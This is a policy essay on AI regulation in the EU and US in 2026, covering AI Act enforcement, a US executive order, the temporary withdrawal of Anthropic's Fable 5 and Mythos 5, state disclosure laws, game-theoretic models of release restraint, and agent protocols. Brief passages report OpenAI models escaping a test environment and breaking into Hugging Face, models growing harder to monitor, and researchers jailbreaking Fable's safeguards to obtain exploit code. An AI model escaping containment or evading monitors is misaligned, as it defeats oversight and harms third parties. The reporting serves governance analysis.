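The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order changes and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The AI Office also opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other developers' models (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

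The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in the EU, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He found the AI Office very cooperative before August. In the requests, however, it assumed that companies had already prepared their documents and had either signed the code or found another way to comply with it. It also asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions.

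The Commission soon came under pressure to go further. In July, OpenAI models had escaped from a restricted test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a recall is the strongest measure in the Act, and the Commission had not previously raised it in public over specific incidents.

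It is unclear whether the Act covers what happened at Hugging Face, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). An AI agent with internet access can cause harm while its developer is still testing it, so the exemption suits such agents less well than it suits products that can hurt people only after they are sold.

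In late November the Commission was still gathering evidence. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

### Complaints from both sides

Critics of the companies say that industry weakened the code. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, objected that developers had separate workshops with the experts who wrote the code, while other participants had far less access. The Commission justified the workshops on the grounds that developers would have to apply the code. It also stresses that independent experts wrote the text with contributions from all kinds of stakeholders.

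The third draft required less than the first on discrimination, which gives these critics some support. But outsiders cannot easily tell whose comments persuaded the experts, and the companies did not get everything they wanted. European digital industry associations were still asking for a more "pragmatic" text in April, in *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025). Meta rejected the final text.

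A more serious weakness is that the Commission depends on what developers tell it. In an open letter, three policy organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. Uuk reports that the signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself. The EU has few staff for this work. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) put the new enforcement team at 38 people. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

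European businesses have the opposite complaint. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause in the Act because they found its rules unclear and overlapping. Within days the Commission publicly ruled out any pause, but four months later it proposed one for the high-risk duties. In the amending regulation, the EU acknowledges that the compliance burden has been "heavier than expected". The regulation extends some of the relief for small companies to medium-sized ones. The Commission also argues that signing the code reduces paperwork for developers of general-purpose models.

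Much of this complaint concerns the high-risk rules, which apply to ordinary businesses that sell AI products. The strictest rules for general-purpose models fall on a few developers, most of them American, so relaxing those rules would do little for a typical European company. The German Marshall Fund also doubts that the Act explains why Europe lags in AI, since many of the Act's provisions were not yet in force when Europe fell behind. The Fund points instead to fragmented capital markets, energy costs, and shortages of talent and computing power.

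Uuk reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, answers the business critics by arguing that regulation can build the trust that innovation depends on. But the Commission has to persuade companies that the rules are light while persuading everyone else that it will enforce them. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's political group, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

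## The United States: industry standards and security controls

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act. Since the 1990s, administrations of both parties have mostly let companies lead on digital technology and asked agencies to write voluntary guidance with industry. In 2026 the Trump administration kept that approach for most AI but began to decide, on national security grounds, when companies could release their most capable models.

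### The 1990s doctrine

The first principle of the Clinton administration's 1997 plan for electronic commerce was that the private sector should lead. Where government had to act, it should aim for a "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple" legal environment. A year later the administration applied this approach to domain names by turning their coordination over to ICANN.

By contrast, the same administration restricted encryption. For most of the decade the government kept strong encryption software under export controls because foreign enemies might use it, so browser makers shipped a weaker version abroad. Companies complained for years that they were losing sales while foreigners got encryption elsewhere, and in 2000 the government relaxed the rules. US policy has combined private leadership with security controls before.

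Under President Biden, federal AI policy was mostly voluntary. Nelson, who helped to shape that policy at the White House, writes in *Regulating AI in the Evolving Transatlantic Landscape* that it relied more on existing laws, guidelines and commitments from 15 leading companies than on new regulation. President Trump revoked Biden's main AI order in January 2025. At a summit in Paris the next month, Vice President JD Vance dismissed concerns about AI risks as "hand-wringing about safety".

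### How NIST writes a framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, publishes technical guidance but cannot punish anyone for ignoring it. NIST developed its AI Risk Management Framework at the request of Congress. It requested information from the public in July 2021, held open workshops, released two drafts for comment and published the final version in January 2023. About 240 organisations contributed, including companies, universities and civil society groups.

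The framework divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A bank that screens loan applications with AI would name the people responsible for the system, work out which applicants it might harm, measure its errors for different groups, and fix or withdraw it if the errors exceeded a limit that the bank sets itself.

Anyone could comment on the drafts, but NIST's staff wrote the text and did not need rough consensus to finish it. In this respect the process resembled the drafting of the EU's code of practice. The main difference is that no statute backs the American framework, though a state can pass one. Texas, for instance, gives companies a legal defence if they substantially follow NIST's guidance on generative AI.

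NIST came closest to a multi-stakeholder body for advanced AI with the consortium it launched in February 2024 alongside its new AI Safety Institute. More than 200 companies, universities, civil society groups and other organisations joined. Their working groups covered managing the risks of generative AI, labelling synthetic content, measuring dangerous capabilities, security, and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). Members had to sign a research agreement with NIST, so joining was harder than subscribing to an IETF mailing list. They advised NIST on its guidance but had no say over whether a company released a model.

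### Testing by private agreement

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI had each signed a testing agreement with the institute in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues.

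These agreements give government experts access to a model before its release, which the consortium's members lacked. But outsiders cannot join the tests, object to the method or appeal against the result, which they may not even see. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), for example, reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the company's safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but it did not include the test results. An IETF working group could not settle a technical question this way, because the people who disagreed would ask to see the evidence.

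### The AI Action Plan

The White House received more than 10,000 public comments before it published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan presented AI as a race to win and called for less regulation, more data centres and the worldwide adoption of American AI systems, hardware and standards. A White House order issued with the plan set up a programme to export complete packages of American AI technology, and also aimed to get other countries to adopt American "governance models".

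Under the plan, CAISI was to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and NIST was to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. The organisations that had contributed to the framework had no way to block the changes because the text belonged to NIST, whereas a new government cannot order changes to a published IETF standard.

The plan criticised much of the international work on AI. It listed the UN, the OECD, the ITU and ICANN among the bodies that had proposed AI frameworks, and said that too many of these efforts favoured burdensome rules, promoted values that were not American or reflected the influence of Chinese companies.

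### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. By May the White House was preparing to become "a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models", as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) put it. A draft executive order would have given the government access to such models for 90 days before release. Trump pulled it hours before the signing, after technology executives objected. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the version he signed on 2 June was much the same but shortened the access period to 30 days.

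White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of Executive Order 14409, sets up the following process:

1. Security agencies develop a classified benchmark that measures how good AI models are at hacking.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".
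3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They might include companies that run power grids or banks and need time to repair their software.

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work. NIST, the agency with the most experience of open drafting, is only consulted. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not directly mention testing or make clear how the new process will relate to CAISI's.

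Developers help design the framework, but the order gives no role to civil society groups, users or other governments. It mentions American states only as possible recipients of security tools, and researchers may receive the government's assessments "as appropriate". The 2023 White House order, by contrast, told agencies to consider the views of industry, academics, civil society, labour unions and allies where feasible. The threshold is secret, which the law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), contrasts with the AI Act, whose criteria are public.

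### A framework the public cannot read

The administration finished the framework on time in early August but declined to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Meta, Nvidia and others joined them at a White House meeting on 4 August, where the companies accepted the arrangement. But a source cited in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) said that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework.

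According to Nolan's sources, the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risks". It seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This spares their developers a review, but some developers worry that customers will prefer rival models that look government-approved.

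The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." In October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covered and who had seen it.

This complaint is more basic than the criticism of ICANN. A charity may find it too expensive to follow 213 ICANN meetings, but it can read the transcripts and the final report.

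### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used a much stronger power. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable had extra safeguards for general use, while Mythos went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. The government learned of their report.

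On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

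Anthropic and the administration disagree about whether this was justified. The company found that every model it tested, including older and smaller ones, could write the same exploit code, and it said the directive gave no details of the security concern. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a report that the company had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic disputed the danger of the flaw and the official criticized the company's conduct.

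On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

The episode also led to work on industry standards. Developers had no common way to judge the severity of a "jailbreak", a method of getting round safeguards, so Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale rates a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. This is close to a coordination problem, because companies and governments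 would all gain from using the same scale. Anthropic invited other industry partners and model providers to help write it, but did not mention civil society.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the voluntary programme was really an involuntary system of licensing or advance approval. It cites as evidence the withdrawal of Fable and the restricted first release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, makes the argument most fully. He accepts that no single step creates a licence, but thinks a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic cannot treat a government request as optional. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

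The government denies this. Section 3 of the order says it must not be read as authorizing any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and formerly his AI and crypto czar, stressed the same clause, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*. A Just Security analysis adds that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement by order without a supporting statute.

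The denial is accurate about the order but not about the government's conduct as a whole. When the Commerce Department lifted the controls, it wrote that a licence was "no longer required" to export either model, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, so export law had required one for 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). When most companies ask the government first because it may act against those that don't, the system can fairly be called informal licensing.

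Many critics support the government having this power but object to how it was used. Another Just Security article praises the benchmark but criticises the review for not being binding. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law. Conner would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with disclosure and court review. He worries about favouritism, and imagines the Republican National Committee getting early access to a model as a "trusted partner" while the Democrats do not. He offers no evidence that this has happened, though outsiders could not check under a secret framework.

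### What the states require

While federal policy moved between these positions, California, New York and Illinois passed their disclosure laws. California's SB 53 came first. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. They published a draft report, took public comments and recommended more transparency, and that recommendation became the basis of SB 53. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same general approach.

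| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Safety framework | Developer must publish it | Developer must publish it | Developer must publish it |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report required |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

All three laws target large developers. New York's applies to those with annual revenue above $500 million and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's also protects employees who report dangers. The Illinois audits are the biggest addition, because a law that requires only disclosure leaves the public to rely on a company's description of its own precautions. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois law, according to Beier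 and MacCarthy's *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (2026).

These laws are less flexible than the federal framework, and much slower to use against a dangerous model. But campaigners and companies could read the bills and lobby legislators before the vote, and anyone can now read the duties the laws impose.

### The attempt to override state law

The administration and its allies in Congress have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. ArcaMax reports that Trump then signed an order in December 2025 telling federal agencies to sue states whose AI laws were "onerous" and to limit their access to some federal money, including broadband funds. The order relied on lawsuits and funding restrictions because an executive order cannot override state law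 as Congress can.

The word "onerous" was left for others to define, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, avoided the question when a House subcommittee asked him in January 2026, according to IAPP. In March the White House published a policy framework that again recommended overriding state laws, according to a summary by Tech Jack Solutions.

Companies have a reasonable argument for one national rule. A developer releases the same model in every state, and 50 different deadlines for reporting the same incident would add cost without making anyone safer. But federal law has so far offered no replacement for state rules. Beier and MacCarthy suggest overriding state law only on biological weapons and cybersecurity, where national security is at stake, and leaving consumer protection and liability to the states. Under their plan, a federal body would license frontier models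 after independent audits, and NIST would set the audit standards with industry, academics and civil society. This would extend the open part of American practice to decisions now made in private.

Congress seems to be moving in this direction. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals in early December, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release. None would override stronger state laws. That same week, without waiting for Congress, a White House group called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

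### Amodei's proposals and the objection to them

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for more regulation than most of his competitors have. His earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared slow political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a whole day to say hello. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined legislation for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

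Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the plan met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Sacks called it "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes regulation to suit itself. The largest developers can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a start-up can. In October Sacks had objected more specifically to a bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would have used the same computing threshold as the AI Act, and Sacks predicted that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

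He has a point that ordinary companies will pass any fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper. That is a reason to raise the threshold regularly, or to exempt small companies by revenue as New York does, but not to exempt the largest developers from the duties. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to read its drafts closely, though the proposed waiting period would also restrict Anthropic.

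Sacks had also argued in September that AI companies do not need Washington's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). This is true of any single company, but Sacks overlooks the restraint problem, because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival. Amodei is asking for a rule that would bind all AI companies.

### The administration's case

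The administration's best argument is that regulation is too slow. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in August that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the process, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026). He wants a flexible network of contacts between government and industry that can respond when something goes wrong. Forty-eight hours is an exaggeration, but the EU's late standards support his general point. The Fable episode also supports it to some extent, since officials and engineers agreed on a new safeguard within three weeks, while the TLS 1.3 standard took more than four years.

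The second argument is that a rule delaying American models gives Chinese developers time to catch up. In June, Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported on two security evaluations that found Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American ones on cybersecurity. If so, holding back an American model does not protect anyone from a Chinese model with similar capabilities.

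Finally, the administration distrusts international bodies that American voters cannot remove, and it has said so at the UN. The EU had a similar reason for having legislators, rather than standards committees, set the AI Act's main duties.

The argument about China is hard to reconcile with what the administration has done. Sacks himself used the argument in June to warn against restricting access to American models. The framework seems to exempt open-weight models, which include the most popular Chinese ones, so the review applies mainly to American companies. Chinese developers do not seek the US government's favor, and a source told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the framework works only on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces".

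Accountability is also weak. Voters can remove a president, but they are not allowed to read the framework, so they cannot judge it. The order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, describes decisions about access to AI as quietly moving from open politics into national security.

The strongest reply is *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026), because it judges the policy by the administration's own goals. Under the Action Plan, the administration wants other countries to depend on American AI. In June, companies in those countries learned that they could lose access on a Friday evening, without warning, because of a dispute they had no part in. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, called it "another wake-up call". Kerry counts 46 countries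 that are spending public money on about 135 AI projects of their own. Many of these must have begun before the embargo, so they show how widespread distrust already was rather than how much the embargo added.

Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how much data American intelligence agencies collected from internet companies. President Obama reassured the public that the programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. His administration later declassified documents, appointed independent reviewers and limited some surveillance of foreigners. Even so, the EU's highest court has twice struck down agreements that let companies send Europeans' data to the United States.

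## When participants comply without being forced

A company that leaves the internet's shared root zone cuts itself off, so nobody has to inspect or fine it. People who want to extend internet governance to AI and people who want states in charge disagree first about whether anything in AI works this way. AI models share no root zone, but some of the software that connects them plays a similar role, and engineers are now writing standards for it. Decisions about when to train or release a dangerous model are very different, because a company can ignore shared rules on them without cutting itself off.

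### Coordination and restraint

The political scientist Arthur Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, asked why self-interested states with no government above them ever make decisions together. He found two situations in which they would. In one, everybody mainly wants to avoid a particular bad result, as drivers want to avoid a collision. A convention such as driving on the right is enough, because anyone who ignores it suffers immediately. Stein called this coordination. The other situation is a problem of restraint. In the 1930s, for example, each country could help itself by raising trade barriers, but together these barriers wrecked international trade. Stein called the remedy collaboration and thought it needed ways to detect cheating and make states comply.

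Under Stein's strict test, an agreement enforces itself only if breaking it harms the violator immediately, and the harm comes from the breach itself rather than from other people's response. The rule to drive on one side of the road meets this test, because a driver who breaks it risks an immediate crash. Tariff agreements fail it because they rely on trading partners to retaliate when a country raises its tariffs. By the same test, reputation does not make an AI company's safety promise self-enforcing, since any damage to the company's good name comes later, and only if others find out and care.

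Coordination can still involve hard bargaining. Stephen Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, studied how states dealt with broadcasting, satellite observation, telecommunications and the radio spectrum. Their main difficulty was agreeing on which of several deals to choose. Each deal would have helped everyone but gave more to some states than to others, and relative power largely decided the result. States made no common rules for broadcasting or satellite observation, because some were much more powerful than others and they disagreed on basic principles. They did make rules for telecommunications and the radio spectrum, because no state could settle these alone, and they changed the rules as power shifted.

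### Three games

Simple games with two players and invented payoffs make these differences easier to see.

In the matching game, two companies each choose between message formats A and B. If they choose the same one, each gets 3, and otherwise both get 0. A company that expects the other to choose A gets 3 by choosing A and nothing by choosing B, so neither has a reason to break an agreement on A. The agreement can last even if B is better. If matching on B gave each company 4, a company that switched alone would still get 0. Anyone with a better design for the root zone is in roughly the same position as that company.

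In the rival-standards game, two companies want a common format but each prefers its own. Agreement on A is worth 3 to the first company and 2 to the second, agreement on B is worth 2 and 3, and a mismatch is worth nothing to either. Once they have settled on A, the second company sticks to it, because switching alone would leave it with 0 instead of 2. Until then, each hopes that the other will give in. If they choose at random, without knowing what the other will do, then in equilibrium each holds out for its own format three times in five. They match only 48 per cent of the time and average 1.2 each, less than the 2 that either would have got by giving in. The company that can commit itself first, or that has too many users for the other to ignore, therefore tends to get its format adopted. Krasner's telecommunications disputes were of this kind.

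In the release game, two developers have each finished a new model and can either hold it back for full testing or release it early. The table shows developer A's payoff first.

| | B tests fully | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A releases early** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests, A gets 4 by releasing early and 3 by testing. If B releases early, A gets 1 by releasing early and 0 by testing. A therefore gains 1 from early release whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both release early and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had tested. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to test does not change the payoffs.

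A penalty can change these payoffs. Suppose a regulator detects an early release with probability *p* and imposes a penalty *s*, which lowers the expected payoff from releasing early by *ps*. Early release is then worth 4 − *ps* if the other developer tests and 1 − *ps* if it does not, while testing is still worth 3 and 0. In both cases, testing is the better choice only when *ps* is greater than 1. If the regulator catches one early release in four, the penalty must exceed 4, the largest payoff in the game. If it catches one in twenty, the penalty must exceed 20.

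The penalty must be higher still if the regulator also wrongly penalises 5 per cent of the developers that did test. A developer that tests then expects to lose 0.05*s* in penalties, so the incentive to test depends on the difference between the probabilities of being penalised without testing (0.25) and with it (0.05). That difference is 0.20, so the penalty must exceed 5.

Developers release models repeatedly, so they might be able to discipline each other without a regulator. Suppose each of two developers tests its models until the other releases one early, and then releases early itself in every later round. A developer that cheats gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round, so it gains nothing overall if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. That threshold is low, but Stein thought that states rarely met the requirements for this kind of cooperation. They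 have to expect the game to continue indefinitely, and the stakes are often so high that each is afraid to be the one that trusted the other. A developer that thinks the next model could decide the race has the same fear. Developers must also be able to see whether their rivals tested, which is what outsiders find hardest to check.

The payoffs cover only the two developers. Stein pointed out that a good result for the players can be bad for everyone else. Companies that fix prices, for instance, restrain themselves from undercutting each other, and their customers pay more as a result. The public may gain more from safety testing than the developers do, so the amount of testing that suits the developers could still be too little.

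The internet has restraint problems too, and its voluntary standards have not solved them. Attackers often flood a website with traffic that carries forged sender addresses. A network operator can filter out such traffic before it leaves the network, but the operator pays for the filter while other networks get the protection. The IETF recommended this filtering in 2000, and many networks still do not do it.

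### Protocols for AI agents

AI comes closest to the matching game when agents exchange messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives an agent a standard way to reach tools and data, such as a calendar or a customer database. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents from different companies find one another and hand over tasks. Before A2A, engineers had to write separate code for each pair of agents, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). A company that doesn't adopt the protocol still has to write that code, so nobody needs to enforce the agreement.

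Both protocols spread quickly. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and has counted more than 10,000 active public servers (programs that offer tools to agents), according to the technology blog Hrimtech. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all support it. Google launched A2A in April 2025 with more than 50 supporting organisations, and a year later it had more than 150, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). An organisation can support a protocol in little more than name, but Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all built A2A into their cloud platforms.

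A2A's adopters include Chinese companies. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that Huawei uses it between the assistant built into its phones and the agents inside apps, and that Tencent's WeChat is connecting to phone assistants in the same way. The US government has restricted exports to Huawei since 2019, but Huawei still adopted a protocol that Google invented because its phones are more useful when apps can work with them. Huawei and Google seem unlikely to agree so easily to delay a product.

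Users of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) have accepted a much less democratic process than the IETF's. Anyone can propose a change to the protocol, and a group of core maintainers, including engineers from Amazon and Microsoft, meets every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals. But under MCP's governance rules, two lead maintainers can veto any decision, though they have to explain their reasons in public. The project calls their role "Benevolent Dictator for Life", an old open-source joke title. As at the IETF, seats belong to individuals rather than companies, but one of the lead maintainers, Den Delimarsky, works for Anthropic, according to a Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement. Users probably tolerate this because they care more about having one protocol than about its details. The open licence also lets anyone copy the specification and develop a rival version if the maintainers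 abuse their position, though the rival would have to win over users.

The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, has hosted MCP since December 2025 and A2A since August 2026. AlgeriaTech (2026) reports that it grew from fewer than 40 members to more than 250 in about eight months. Companies dominate it. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) announced the 43 in May, 12 of them associate members. Its associate members include Consumer Reports, several universities, the government of New South Wales and the US Army, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's own list. The membership is broader than a trade association's, but consumers and campaigners have very little representation.

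The companies behind the protocols have also faced something like the rival-standards game. IBM merged its own protocol for communication between agents into A2A in August 2025. In January 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released a joint extension to MCP that lets tools display charts and forms inside a conversation. They built it partly on a kit OpenAI had already developed, and the Agentic AI Foundation credits the neutral foundation with making the partnership possible. Compromise is easier here than over the root zone because one program can support several protocols at once. For the same reason, a company that abandoned MCP would lose many ready-made connections but could stay on the internet, so it is under less pressure to conform than a company that uses the root zone.

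People can follow a protocol willingly and still neglect some of its rules. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) reports that MCP's July 2026 revision requires programs to check which login server sent a reply. The check blocks attacks in which a hostile server poses as a trusted one. A programmer who left it out would probably notice nothing wrong until an attack happened, whereas a mistake in the message format would break the connection on first use.

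### Agent identity

An A2A agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Since March 2026, the publisher has been able to sign the card cryptographically so that others can verify who issued it. Everybody gains from a common card format, but choosing whose signatures to trust is closer to the rival-standards game, because an organisation that vouches for agents gains business and influence. No single body makes that choice. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) names more than half a dozen organisations working on different parts of AI standards, from the OpenID Foundation to the ITU, although she found less direct duplication between the W3C and the IETF than people might expect.

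Some operators do not want their agents identified. A shopping agent benefits if the shop knows whom it represents, but a program that collects pages from websites whose owners object does better if it looks like a human visitor. Digiday reports that many such programs are indistinguishable from people. A signature therefore helps only if the recipient turns away agents that lack one. Payment companies are well placed to do this. More than 60 organisations support an extension to A2A for payments, and a related protocol can record cryptographic evidence that the user agreed to a purchase. If payment companies refused requests without such evidence, shopping agents would have to provide it. News sites are in a weaker position, because they would lose most of their readers if they turned away every unidentified visitor.

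A signature also shows only who published the card. The owner of a properly signed agent can still use it for fraud, although the signature helps the victim work out whom to sue.

### What AI crawlers may take

Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, which pages not to collect. The IETF published the format as a standard in 2022, but a crawler can still ignore the file. In early 2025 the IETF set up a working group called AI Preferences to give websites a standard way to state more specific preferences, such as that search engines may use a page but AI developers may not train on it. The group is writing one document that defines the categories of use and another that explains how a site attaches its preferences to its pages.

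The members agree that a common signal would be useful but disagree about what it should cover. An earlier last call inside the group failed to reach consensus, and the chairs decided to cut back the contentious terms, according to notes from the IETF group. The April 2026 version of the IETF's *AI Preference Vocabulary* carried a warning that it did not reflect consensus. The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* shows that the group had planned to have both documents ready as proposed standards in August. In November participants were still arguing about the use of pages when a model answers a question, according to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026). Alissa Cooper, a former chair of the IETF, runs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre. She writes that the group had come close to a definition of AI training and, after a more heated discussion,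 had mostly agreed on one for search.

Four companies then went ahead without the group. On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted his own proposal, and around the same day Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced plans to support it. Normally a site addresses each rule in robots.txt to a named crawler and has to add a rule whenever a new crawler appears. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* describes how a site can instead address a rule to a purpose, such as AI training, and every participating crawler should obey it. The rule uses the existing format, so many crawlers can already read it.

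Kelley's document has no formal standing at the IETF, where anyone may submit a draft and people submit more than 1,000 a year. But Cooper thinks the signal may become the standard in practice if the four companies use it and websites adapt. Microsoft is giving some sites little choice about adapting. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that sites that rely on two older tags to opt out of Microsoft's AI uses will lose that protection on 1 March 2027 unless they switch. The choice websites face resembles the matching game, because a signal is almost useless if the largest crawlers do not recognise it.

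The content of the signal looks more like the result of a rival-standards game that the companies won. It covers training but gives publishers no equivalent way to state a preference about search, although Google and Microsoft together have almost the whole web search market. Cooper argues that they could easily have included one, since the working group had already drafted a definition. The signal will not mean quite the same thing everywhere. Rijo reports that at Google it will also cover "grounding", where Gemini looks up pages to answer a question. However, the companies did use the group's definition of training, and publishers get a simpler opt-out now instead of waiting for a consensus that may never be reached.

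Obeying the signal is a restraint problem, because a developer that ignores it can collect pages that its competitors have left alone. The site may never find out, since a crawler can hide its identity and nobody outside the company can see which pages went into a training set. In terms of the release game, *p* is low.

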